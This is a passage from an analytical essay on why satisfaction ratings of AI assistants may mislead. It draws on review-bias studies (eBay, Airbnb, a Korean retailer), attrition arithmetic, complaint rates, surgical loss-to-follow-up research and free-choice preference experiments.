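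Extreme reviews made up a smaller share of the total among customers who had received an email. On the first day after travel, 55% of their reviews were extreme, compared with 61% from customers who had not received it, and comparisons on later days gave similar results. This is what we would expect if people with mild opinions are quicker to forget, because an email should then bring back mostly them. If people with strong opinions were instead more eager to write or simply more numerous, the email should have brought in mostly extreme reviews, and the extreme share should not have fallen.

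Forgetting thus seems to be at least part of the explanation, but most reviews were still extreme after a reminder. The definition of "extreme" is also broad, covering ratings of one, two, three and six on the website's six-point scale. Of all reviews, 44% were sixes and under 2% were ones. Karaman (2020) likewise found in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* that asking customers for reviews makes the results more representative.

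Offering money for reviews has a similar effect. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analyzed an experiment on about 655,000 Airbnb listings that had no reviews yet. Airbnb emailed guests who had not written a review about eight or nine days after checking out. For half of the listings, the email was an ordinary reminder, and for the other half it offered a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the response rate from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41.

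That small drop understates the difference between people who reviewed only because of the coupon and those who would have reviewed anyway. If the offer did not change what the latter wrote, the additional reviews averaged about 4.28 stars. Of these reviews, 47% gave three or four stars, compared with 34% in the control group, while about 4% in both groups gave one or two. The coupon therefore brought in a larger share of people who had found their stay acceptable or good but not perfect.

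Even among guests offered a coupon for writing a review, those who did not write one were more likely to have complained to Airbnb during their stay than those who did. If the 63% who did not write one had worse stays than the guests who did, the average rating of 4.41 was still too high.

### Whether more reviews help buyers

Airbnb's coupon program made reviews more representative but did not help guests choose better. Fradkin and Holtz found that it had no detectable effect on nights sold or revenue over the next 120 days. Guests who later stayed at listings in the coupon group complained about as often as other guests and booked slightly fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, which suggests that their stays were no better and perhaps a little worse.

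How Airbnb worked at the time explains much of this result. Listings entered the experiment only after receiving a booking, so they could already attract guests without a review. Listings in the control group typically got their first review only six days later than those in the coupon group. Airbnb also displayed a star rating only after three reviews and rounded it to the nearest half star, which hid most of the effect of one additional rating. The paid reviews were also less informative. A paid four-star review tended to follow a worse stay than an unpaid one, so the coupon brought in reviewers who were more critical but still generous given the stay they had.

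Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales*, studied a South Korean clothing retailer whose customers reviewed only about 9% of their purchases. The retailer sent text messages asking for reviews from the start of each month until its monthly allowance ran out, so whether a customer received one depended largely on the delivery date. Choi and colleagues used this variation to estimate that an additional review reduced the rate at which later buyers returned the product by 8.1% on average, and by up to 11.9% when the product had few or no reviews.

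These benefits came from a site where about 90% of ratings were five stars, so the average rating probably contributed little to them. Reviewers could add photos and give their height, weight and usual size, which helps someone choose a jacket even if every reviewer loved it.

The messages worked least well for products with no reviews, where a review was most valuable. Their estimated effect on the chance of a review was 0.4% for these products, compared with 1.7% where it was largest. Choi and colleagues think people are reluctant to write the first review. Requests may also reduce later spending. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Karaman found that customers later spent less on a brand that had asked them for a review.

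### What decides the direction

Whether reviews overstate or understate satisfaction depends on what reviewing requires of people and what they get out of it. Effort discourages people who do not feel strongly. In a laboratory experiment by the economist Jonathan Lafky, cited by Brandes and colleagues, people were more likely to share extreme reviews when reviewing cost them something than when it was free. The average rating rises if complaining takes more effort than praising. From 2005, eBay required members to complete a tutorial before they could leave a neutral or negative rating, so silence was, in Digitopoly's words, "the cheaper option" for dissatisfied buyers.

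The threat of retaliation keeps critics in particular from leaving reviews. On websites where only the customer leaves a rating, about two-thirds of reviews are extreme, including a noticeable number at the bottom of the scale. In the data that Brandes and colleagues compiled, sites where both parties rate each other had an even larger share of extreme reviews, but all the additional ones were at the top.

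Dissatisfied customers can also be underrepresented in reviews when they have another way to complain. Nosko and Tadelis found that eBay's buyers filed complaints far more often than they left negative ratings, even when sellers could no longer retaliate directly. A buyer who gets a refund by complaining may see little point in also leaving a bad rating. Where a public review is the only way to get a company's attention, angry customers have more reason to write one, and reviews could overrepresent bad experiences instead.

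Requests for reviews reduce the bias when they reach everyone and make responding easy, because they bring in people who would not otherwise have responded. They could increase it if a company asked only the customers it expected to be pleased. A thumbs-down on an AI assistant's answer carries no risk of retaliation and takes about as much effort as a thumbs-up, so eBay's ratio of 26 to 1 can't be used to estimate the ratio for AI assistants.

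## Users who leave and users who regret in silence

People who review a product often differ from its other users, who may in turn differ from everyone who tried it, including those who have since left.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers respond when a product disappoints them. Exit means leaving, for example by switching to a competitor, and voice means complaining to the seller in the hope of an improvement. Hirschman thought exit generally required no sacrifice from customers who felt no loyalty, whereas voice took time, effort and sometimes money. A company that loses customers learns that something is wrong, but without complaints it may not learn what.

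In one of Hirschman's examples, a public school declines and the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. They are also the ones who could have pointed to exactly what was failing. The same could happen with an AI assistant, because an accountant who notices its arithmetic errors has a reason to leave that users who cannot spot them don't have.

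People complain more when they have few alternatives. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which customers are more likely to complain in markets with few sellers, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. Someone who dislikes one AI assistant can often switch to another within minutes, so many dissatisfied users probably leave instead of complaining.

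Unhappy or badly served people can be missing from a company's negative reports for three reasons:

1. They left, and the company no longer asks them.
2. They stayed and regret it, but say nothing.
3. The product harmed them, and they do not know it.

Suppose three people use an AI assistant to prepare their tax returns. Ana spots a mistake and goes back to her accountant. Ben decides his accountant was better, but he has paid for a year, so he keeps using the assistant and doesn't complain. Carla never discovers that the assistant missed a deduction worth $800. If the company surveyed all three and they answered honestly, it would learn that Ana and Ben were dissatisfied, but Carla would say she was pleased. Some people voice regret later, including to Anthropic's assistant Claude, but only after they notice that something went wrong.

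### How attrition raises approval

Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant at the same time. It satisfies 600 and disappoints 400, and nobody changes their mind. Each month, 5% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied users leave.

| Time since start | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Approval among users | Retention over the past month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 600 | 400 | 60% | – |
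| 1 month | 570 | 280 | 67% | 85% |
| 2 months | 542 | 196 | 73% | 87% |
| 3 months | 514 | 137 | 79% | 88% |

Approval has risen by 19 percentage points although the assistant's quality has not changed. Monthly retention has risen too, because many of the users most likely to leave have already left. A manager who saw both figures rise would naturally conclude that the product was getting better.

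The odds formula for missing reports also works for attrition, with the rates at which people stay in place of the rates at which they report:

odds of approval after *t* months = 600/400 × (0.95/0.70)ᵗ

The odds of approval rise by a factor of about 1.36 each month. Approval reaches 90% after six months and 98% after a year, when only about a third of the original users remain. Selective reporting among the remaining users then changes the measured approval. If dissatisfied users were four times as likely as satisfied ones to press a rating button, the 79% approval at three months would appear as 48%. If satisfied users were four times as likely to press it, approval would appear as 94%.

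New arrivals slow the rise but do not prevent it. If another 1,000 people with the same mix of opinions joined every month, the assistant would eventually have 12,000 satisfied users and about 1,330 dissatisfied ones, and approval would settle at 90%. If the number of new users grew by 20% each month, recent arrivals would make up a larger share of the total, and approval would settle at 75%. Once monthly sign-ups leveled off, approval would climb from 75% toward 90%, again with no change in the assistant.

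A company can avoid being misled by dividing the number of satisfied users by the number of people who started. After three months, 514 of the original 1,000 are still using the assistant and satisfied, and about 349 have left. The assistant satisfied 51% of the people who tried it if every leaver was dissatisfied, and 86% if every leaver was satisfied. That range is wide, but it contains the true figure of 60%, which the 79% approval rate overstates.

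The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two rates of leaving, and the gap in this example is invented. On Meta's chatbot, early approval predicted only slightly higher retention.

### What staying and leaving reveal

Retention avoids selective reporting, but people often stay or leave for reasons that have little to do with whether the product helped them.

Some users have no alternative. An employee whose company has bought one assistant and blocked the others will probably keep using it even if it is poor. Suppose the users in the example had annual contracts, so that dissatisfied users left no faster than satisfied ones. Monthly retention would be 95%, and approval would stay at 60%. The assistant would look better on retention and worse on approval than the same assistant without contracts, even though people liked both equally.

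Other users stay because they have come to depend on the product. A programmer who has relied on an assistant for two years may have forgotten how to do parts of the job alone, and some developers are already unwilling to work without AI. Their continued use could mean that the assistant is very valuable, that their skills have faded, or both. Retention only indicates that staying now seems better to them than leaving. To know whether they benefited, we would have to compare their present situation with how things would be if they had never started using the assistant.

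Some users leave because the product solved their problem. Someone who consults an assistant throughout a dispute with a landlord may have no reason to open it again once the landlord returns the deposit. This person looks the same in the retention figures as one who left in disgust. An assistant that settled such disputes in one month would have lower retention than one that took six months.

Retention is therefore better evidence of benefit when people can switch easily and have a recurring need. Daily translation work meets these conditions better than a legal dispute or a course of study.

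### How many dissatisfied customers complain

Business writers often claim that almost no dissatisfied customers complain. *Dealing with Customer Complaints*, from the textbook *Marketing Management*, says that about 5% do and that the other 95% "just stop buying". If that were right, a company could assume that nearly all silent customers are dissatisfied and will leave.

The claim probably goes back to the research firm TARP, whose figure was narrower. The US Office of Consumer Affairs credited TARP with finding that for every complaint to headquarters, another 26 consumers have problems. One in 27 is about 4%, but the office's *Consumer Relation Facts for Business* applies the ratio only to complaints made to headquarters. *In the Mind of the Complaining Customer*, from the book *A Complaint Is a Gift*, reports TARP's results more fully: between 1% and 5% of dissatisfied customers complain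 to management or headquarters, about 45% complain to the staff who serve them, and about half leave without complaining. Many of the supposedly silent customers had therefore complained to the staff who served them.

Not everyone who says nothing leaves. Goodman (2017), in *Quantifying the Impact of Service in Multiple Countries*, concludes that companies needlessly lose at least one customer for every four who do not complain. So up to three of those four may have had a problem, kept quiet and stayed.

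In *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, Best and Andreasen (1977) interviewed 2,419 people in 34 US cities by telephone in early 1975 and asked about 34 kinds of products and services. The respondents described 8,063 problems. Their households took no action on 60% of these and complained to the seller about 31%. In another 6% of cases they only changed seller, brand or buying habits, which Best and Andreasen counted as exit, using Hirschman's term. Many of the problems were minor, and people often objected to prices because inflation was high. When people named a problem unprompted and it concerned more than the price, they complained in about half of cases.

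The complaint rate is even higher for serious problems. In Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Key Findings & Implications from the 2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020), 72% of households that had a problem in the past year complained about their most serious one.

| What the figure counts | Share that led to a complaint | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to headquarters only | About 4% | TARP, according to OCA |
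| Complaints to the seller about any problem, including price | 31% | Best and Andreasen |
| Complaints about problems named without prompting, excluding price-only ones | 52% | Best and Andreasen |
| Complaints about a household's most serious problem of the year | 72% | Customer Care Measurement & Consulting |

Whether people complain depends on the type of fault as well as its seriousness. Best and Andreasen separated manifest problems, such as a broken product or a wrong bill, from matters of judgment, such as poor design or workmanship. Of the problems that people named without prompting, they complained about 66% of the manifest ones and 42% of those involving judgment. They also complained about 65% of problems with appliance repairs but only 33% of those with medical or dental care and 29% of those with legal services. A crash is a manifest fault in an AI assistant, but users may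 not feel qualified to complain about its mediocre legal advice.

People also consider whether complaining will achieve anything. According to *The effects of customer service on consumer complaining behavior*, the main difference between dissatisfied customers who seek redress and those who leave and criticize the seller to others is how likely they think a complaint is to succeed. Users who doubt that pressing a thumbs-down button will change anything likewise have little reason to press it.

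Customers who say nothing are not always the ones most likely to leave. *When Will We Ever Learn* (Grainer, Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2017) describes a 1976 survey of 2,513 US households in which even people who complained and got an unsatisfactory response were nine percentage points more loyal to the brand than people who had not complained. The relationship reversed in later surveys, and by 2020 dissatisfied complainers were 22 points less loyal than people who had not complained. The surveys used slightly different response categories, but the change of direction is a good reason not to infer loyalty or disloyalty from silence.

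### Problems behind satisfactory ratings

Best and Andreasen also found problems that the initial ratings had missed. After people rated a purchase as satisfactory or somewhat satisfactory, interviewers asked how it could have been better for the household. In about one in six cases, the answer described a problem like those that dissatisfied buyers reported. Not all of these answers expressed regret, because the question invited criticism and a buyer can be satisfied overall while wishing for a better zipper.

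Households with the lowest income, education and occupational status reported problems with about 16% of the kinds of products and services they bought, compared with 22% for those with the highest. Best and Andreasen doubted that the poorer households were buying better goods. They suggested that people who expect shoddy products may not regard shoddiness as a problem, or may feel powerless to protest. If AI users behave similarly, those who expect the least could appear to be among the best served.

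Best and Andreasen left out defects that consumers can rarely detect, such as harmful substances in food, cars that protect their occupants poorly in a crash, and unnecessary surgery. Someone who recovers well from an operation they didn't need may be grateful to the surgeon. Carla's missed tax deduction is similar, and no increase in the response rate would reveal it.

### Regret after surgery

Hospitals know who had an operation, so medical researchers can count the people who do not reply and sometimes find them. They call a patient's disappearance from a study "loss to follow-up". Studies of decision regret, which ask patients whether they think they made the right choice, often lose many patients this way.

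In *Decision regret following surgical management of pilonidal disease*, Banks reports low regret among UK patients treated for a condition that causes painful cavities near the tailbone, despite significant rates of complications and failed treatment. However, the six-month data covered only three-quarters of patients. Some wounds take longer than six months to heal, and the disease can return years later, so even the patients who replied may have answered too early.

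Missing replies are a larger concern in *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, a study of men who had surgery to remove the prostate. The researchers contacted 5,797 men, and 3,408 (59%) returned the questionnaires. Those who did not respond had a lower quality of life, were more likely to have had cancer that had spread beyond the prostate, and had more often taken a passive role in the decision to operate. These differences are a reason to suspect that the replies understate regret, though they don't prove that the men who did not respond regretted surgery more.

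Other patients who drop out of contact are no worse off. Solberg, Sørlie and colleagues (2011), in *Would loss to follow-up bias the outcome evaluation of patients*, studied 633 people who had lower-back surgery at a Norwegian hospital. Two years later, 142 of them had neither attended a follow-up visit nor returned a questionnaire, even after a reminder. The researchers reached 138 of these by telephone. Among both these patients and those who had replied, 91% said the operation had brought them at least some benefit, and the two groups did not differ significantly in pain or quality of life. Most of the missing patients had forgotten to reply. Complications had been more common among the patients who did reply, at 6% compared with 1%.

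Before the calls, the share of patients who benefited could have been anywhere from 71% to 93%. Afterwards it was about 91%, with almost nobody missing. The comparison is weaker because the researchers interviewed the missing patients about three years after surgery and asked them to recall how they had felt two years after it, and because people may be more polite on the telephone than on paper. Solberg and colleagues also cite several studies in which people who dropped out of clinical trials had worse outcomes than those who stayed.

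In some clinics, patients stop coming because they feel well. *Long term biopsychosocial outcomes and their associations after total knee arthroplasty* covers 492 people who had a knee replaced, 354 of whom did not return for long-term follow-up. The most common reason, given by 132 of them, was that they had no pain or other symptoms. Another 56 stayed away because the journey was long. *Favourable prognosis of trigeminal neuralgia when enrolled in a multidisciplinary management program* describes a program for people with severe facial pain in which researchers lost 33 patients to follow-up. Nine had declined further follow-up because they were satisfied with their treatment and four because they were not. Nine of the other 20 had died, moved abroad or had a medical condition unrelated to the facial pain.

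A larger study supports the same conclusion. *Association between outpatient follow-up and incidence of revision* found that, among more than 20,000 hip and knee replacements, repeat surgery was more common in patients who attended long-term follow-up than in those who did not. Patients in pain have more reason to see a surgeon, although check-ups may also reveal problems that would otherwise be missed.

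A follow-up clinic mostly serves people who still have symptoms, so satisfied patients have little reason to return. People for whom an AI assistant works well have more reason to return, because it can keep helping them. Those who stop using it are therefore probably less satisfied on average than patients who skip a check-up, but this is a guess until someone asks them.

### Why people stop using AI

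Researchers have published only a few studies of people who stopped using AI products. Most of these studies are about companion chatbots, which people treat as friends or romantic partners, rather than general assistants.

Some users leave because the product changes. People interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) described software updates and memory failures that damaged their relationships with AI partners. One man stopped confiding in his companion after arguments with his mother because he would have had to explain everything again. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports a similar case. A woman created a shy male friend on the Chinese platform Xingye and left after the character became more and more flirtatious without her choosing it. These people's earlier approval may have been accurate for the product as it was then, but surveys of current users would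 miss their later disappointment.

Other users leave because they change their minds about how the product has affected them. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined posts by teenagers who used the companion service Character.AI. They most often wanted to cut down because they increasingly realized how badly the app had affected their lives. One had quit after spending "the whole summer talking to AI" instead of getting closer to a real relationship. Others regretted their use and asked on Reddit how to stop, but they were still using the app, so a company measuring retention would count them as successes.

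Some of the teenagers left the app after they began having new social interactions. The chatbot might have helped them through a lonely period, or it might have kept them from making friends sooner. Others left because they were frustrated with the app's censorship. A company that doesn't know why users left could easily respond to the wrong problem.

People who use AI for practical tasks can leave with even less notice. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English (AI-IDLE)* (2026) points out that students who learn English with AI in their own time can quietly disengage, since no teacher or exam requires them to continue. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) found that satisfaction reduced teachers' intention to stop using AI, while anxiety about things like data and unreliable output increased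 it. This supports the idea that dissatisfied users leave faster, but the survey did not measure whether teachers actually stopped.

Interviews and Reddit posts by users of AI companions explain why some people leave, but they cannot show how common each reason is. Studies based on them also miss people who closed an app and forgot about it. To estimate how much attrition inflates an assistant's approval, a company would need to survey users who left and compare how quickly satisfied and dissatisfied users leave.

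## Whether choosing a product makes people like it more

Carla would rate her tax assistant highly because she never learned of its $800 mistake. Other people might overrate an assistant merely because they picked it. If they do, the third premise behind the 90% rating is false.

It is hard to test whether choosing a product makes people like it more, because people mostly choose what they already like. Someone who picked one assistant over another and rates it nine out of ten may be rationalizing the choice, or may have known beforehand which one was the better fit. For about fifty years, the standard experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

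### The free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm published that experiment in 1956, and researchers have repeated it many times since. Participants rate a set of items, such as appliances or art prints, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the whole set again. On average, they rate the item they chose higher the second time and the item they rejected lower. Researchers add the sizes of these two changes and call the total the spread.

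Most psychologists attributed the spread to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. A shopper who chooses the toaster over the coffee maker still knows that the toaster has faults and the coffee maker has good points. Both thoughts conflict with the decision, so the shopper comes to like the toaster more and the coffee maker less.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) proved that the experiment can produce a spread even if choosing changes nobody's preferences. The proof assumes only that ratings and choices both partly reflect what people like, and that ratings contain some error.

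Suppose Dana has used two AI assistants. Her settled opinion, measured without error, would be 5.5 out of 10 for one and 4.5 for the other. Her rating on any given day is a little too high or too low, and in the first survey she happens to give both a 5.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True liking | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| First rating | 5 | 5 |
| Dana's decision | Chosen | Rejected |
| Second rating, on average | 5.5 | 4.5 |
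| Change | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Dana's opinion never changed, but her spread is one point, so a researcher would conclude that she had talked herself into her choice. Errors in her first ratings hid her preference for A, which her choice then revealed. Her second ratings had new errors and came out closer to her real opinion.

People do not always choose the item they like more. Let *g* be the true gap in liking between two items with equal first ratings, and *p* the chance that someone chooses the better-liked one. People who choose it show an average spread of *g*, and people who choose the other show −*g*, so:

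average spread = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*g* = (2*p* − 1)*g*

If people like one item one point more than the other and choose it 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.6 points. The spread disappears only if the two items are truly tied or people choose at random.

Control groups did not solve the problem. Researchers often compared the participants who chose with others who rated the items twice without choosing. Before making the comparison, they dropped anyone whose choice contradicted their first rating, typically about a quarter of those who chose. They could not drop the equivalent people from the control group because nobody knew what those people would have chosen.

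The error was also hard to notice because it produces the same pattern that dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with participants whose preferences never changed, and found a clear spread after close choices but almost none after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts this difference because an easy choice gives people little to feel uncomfortable about.

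Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in a study of four-year-olds. The researchers picked three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, let the child choose between two of them, then offered a choice between the rejected sticker and the third. Children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting it had made them like it less. But a child who prefers the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B) must rank them and the third sticker (C) as ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C in only one of these orders. If the three orders are equally likely, children with fixed tastes would take B about 33% of the time.

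To measure how much of the usual spread comes from selection, Chen and Risen asked students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some students made the choice before the second ranking and others made it after. A choice made after the second ranking cannot have affected it, so any spread in that group must come from selection.

| | Spread when people chose between the rankings | Spread when people chose after both rankings |
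|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (80 students) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Experiment 2 (100 students) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

The small difference in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. Those students made a dozen choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they chose, so they may have had little to rationalize. In the second experiment, students knew they would get the print they chose, and the difference grew to a full place, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Selection alone therefore produced about 80% of the spread in the first experiment and about half in the second.

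### Experiments that remove the selection effect

Chen and Risen's objection makes a spread in the original experiment poor evidence for rationalization, but does not rule rationalization out. Researchers therefore began using designs that selection cannot distort.

Izuma and Murayama combined the first four corrected studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. An earlier analysis of uncorrected studies had put the effect at 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They estimated *d* at 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and found no sign that journals had published only the successful studies.

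Choosing does seem to make people like things more, though by less than psychologists once thought. Chen and Risen's second experiment found an effect close to the average, with a *d* of about 0.38. The chosen print moved up and the rejected print moved down by a combined total of one place in a ranking of 15.

Researchers can eliminate selection by letting people believe they are choosing when they are not. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues, who told participants that the names of two vacation destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read consciously. The screen actually showed nonsense strings, so the participants' choices could not reflect their tastes. They still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, and their ratings did not change when a computer picked for them. The evidence was fairly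 weak, since the result was significant only by a lenient, one-sided test.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) got a larger effect with a card trick in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. They showed 40 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some randomly chosen pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed at most a third of the swaps, counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

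The swaps changed what people liked. When participants saw the same pairs again, they picked the same face as before in 93% of the unswapped pairs but only 57% of the swapped ones. At the end, they rated each face by itself on a ten-point scale. Rejected faces averaged 5.2 when a swap had led participants to believe they had chosen them, and 4.6 otherwise. Extra time looking at the rejected face does not seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, people who spent ten seconds looking at a face they knew they had rejected changed their minds less often than people who believed they had chosen it. But participants had also argued for the face they were holding, so the experiment can't separate the effect of believing in a choice from the effect of defending it.

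People are just as easy to fool about AI answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

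Wu's participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, so many may have forgotten which one they had chosen. Most accepted a choice they had never made, which makes it plausible that people could rationalize a choice between AI answers. But the participants did not rate the answers again, so the experiment does not show that their approval rose.

### A test with real money

Most of these experiments asked people how much they liked something. In *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether choosing affects later decisions about money and found no effect.

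The researchers used eight gambles with stated odds and prizes. Participants first chose between each gamble and an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse, such as one with the same prizes but a smaller chance of the larger prize. The researchers randomly assigned which kind of alternative each participant saw, which in effect determined whether that person would choose or reject the eight gambles. Participants then chose between each of these gambles and a new one, with no obvious winner, and the researchers paid out one of their decisions.

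If choosing a gamble makes people like it more, those who had chosen the eight gambles should have picked them more often in the second round than those who had rejected them. They picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had registered their plan in advance and analyzed 586 people, slightly fewer than the 650 they had calculated they would need to detect a small effect. With averages this close, a few dozen more participants would probably not have changed the conclusion.

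This result counts against the idea that any act of choosing makes people like what they chose. It is weaker evidence about hard choices, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge, because people who turn down a plainly worse gamble sacrifice nothing and so have nothing to rationalize. The lack of sacrifice cannot be the whole explanation, since Sharot's participants gave up nothing either. Another likely reason is that a gamble with printed odds is hard to reinterpret, whereas people can imagine a vacation in Greece as better or worse than they did before. An AI assistant seems more like the vacation, because few users can say exactly how good its answers are.

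### Memory for chosen options

Someone who rates an assistant after months of use relies on memory, which choosing can also distort. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson gave students four scenarios: one with two job candidates, one with two blind dates, and two that each had a pair of potential roommates. Each option had good and bad features. In one roommate scenario, the first roommate was "rarely in a bad mood" but often drank until passing out at parties, and the second had a car to lend but poor table manners.

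The students chose an option and spent between 5 and 45 minutes on unrelated tasks. They then saw a list of the original features mixed with new ones, and had to say whether each feature belonged to one option, the other or neither. For each student, the researchers calculated how far these answers favored option A:

score = (share of good features assigned to A + share of bad features assigned to B) − (share of bad features assigned to A + share of good features assigned to B)

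A student who assigned 60% of the good features and 30% of the bad ones to A, and 40% of the good and 50% of the bad to B, would score 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4. This score could be positive without bias, because A's good points might be easier for everyone to remember. The researchers therefore subtracted the average score for the scenario, divided by the standard deviation, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. The resulting asymmetry score averages zero if people's choices are unrelated to what they remember and is positive if their memories favor what they chose.

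| Scenario | Students | All features | Good features | Bad features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Roommates, first version | 77 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Roommates, second version | 172 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Roommates, second version, rejecting one instead of choosing | 207 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Students' memories favored the option they had chosen in every scenario, mainly because they credited it with too many good features. They were much less likely to attribute its bad features to the other option. In some scenarios they also credited their choice with good features that neither option had. They had not seen those features when they chose, so at least part of the distortion must have arisen while they were remembering.

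Selection could still explain some of this choice-supportive memory. A student might choose a roommate because certain good points stood out, and later remember those points best for the same reason. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, avoided this problem by changing what people believed they had chosen. A week after students made several such choices, the researchers reminded them of their decisions, but two of the reminders were false. Among the 48 students who showed no doubt about the false reminders, the asymmetry score was 0.50 in favor of the option they wrongly believed they had chosen. With correct reminders it was 0.47.

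So when people's memory is hazy, they seem to infer from having chosen an option that it was probably the one with the good features. That is a sensible guess, and people could make it without any wish to feel good about their decision. A user who remembers picking an assistant over a rival could likewise credit it with a good answer that the rival gave during a free trial.

It is uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed the research and judged the evidence solid for one kind of error, in which people assign a real feature to the wrong option when picking the answer from a list. They judged the evidence much weaker for other errors and other kinds of test. For example, Depping and Freund asked people to choose between travel packages or hospitals and then recall the features without a list,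 and found no bias toward the chosen option. Answering a satisfaction survey is more like this task, because users aren't given a list of everything the assistant did.

### Products that someone else picked

Many people use an AI assistant they did not choose, because their employer bought it or it came with their phone. If the bias in memory comes from people's reasoning about their own choices, these users should not have it.

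Lind and colleagues describe a 2003 study of 94 students involving choices between houses, roommates and cars. Students who chose for themselves later remembered their choices too favorably, while those to whom the researchers assigned an option did not. In another study, researchers told some participants that their assigned option was the one that would suit them best. These participants' memories favored the option about as much as if they had chosen it themselves.

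An employee who finds an assistant already installed should therefore have little reason to remember it favorably. The bias may return if the company announces that its experts tested six assistants and picked the best one for the staff. The same could be true of a phone owner who trusts the manufacturer's judgment.

Ratings from users who were assigned a product should be less affected by rationalization than ratings from users who chose it. But comparing the two doesn't cleanly measure how much choosing inflates ratings, because people who choose may also get a product that suits them better.

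This difficulty affects the most direct test with an AI product. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or another person, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in another. Among the 944 participants in the main analysis, only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's.

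The researchers randomized who got the AI, not who got a choice, so the study doesn't establish that choosing the AI improved people's experience of it, as the title might suggest. People who asked for the AI already thought more highly of it before any conversation. They expected an AI to be less judgmental than a person, to keep their secrets better and to give better advice. Their higher ratings could reflect these expectations, a better fit, the pleasure of getting what they asked for or rationalization. Whatever the reason, the ratings of people who choose an AI product can be a poor guide to how others would rate it.

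Shi and colleagues also found that talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. So people can come to like an assistant just by using it, and an employee's rating may rise over time even if the employee didn't choose the assistant and has no choice to defend.

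A cleaner test would let half of a group of new users choose between two assistants that, unknown to them, differ only in name, and would assign one to the other half. Because neither assistant could suit a user better, any difference in ratings between the two halves would have to come from choosing.

### When regret is stronger

Mather and colleagues also considered the opposite tendency, buyer's remorse, in which after choosing, people dwell on the good features of what they gave up and the bad features of what they got. On average their students did the reverse, but the results also suggest when remorse could be stronger. Students recognized bad features more reliably than good ones and were better at remembering which option the bad ones belonged to. In the blind-date scenario, they were slightly more likely to assign bad features to the date they had chosen, though this could be chance.

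A clear fault is therefore harder to explain away than a vague weakness. Ben can compare his tax assistant with his accountant, and choosing the assistant has not made him like it. Mather and colleagues suggest that people may remember important real-life decisions in more detail, which would make this kind of error less likely. But they also point out that the wish to have chosen well could be stronger when the choice is real.

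Disappointment can also come from how people choose. Suppose two assistants both deserve a 5, but a short trial of each leaves a user with an impression of either 4 or 6, with equal chances. Users pick whichever made the better impression. Three-quarters of them have at least one impression of 6, so the average impression of the chosen assistant is 5.5. With longer use they learn that it deserves a 5, and their opinion falls by half a point on average. Dana's ratings rose because her first rating was too low, but users who choose by first impressions more often start with one that is too high.

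These users would have done no better with the other assistant, but some will probably believe they would have and regret their choice. The effect is stronger when people choose among many products after a brief trial, because the product they choose is more likely to have won through a lucky first impression.

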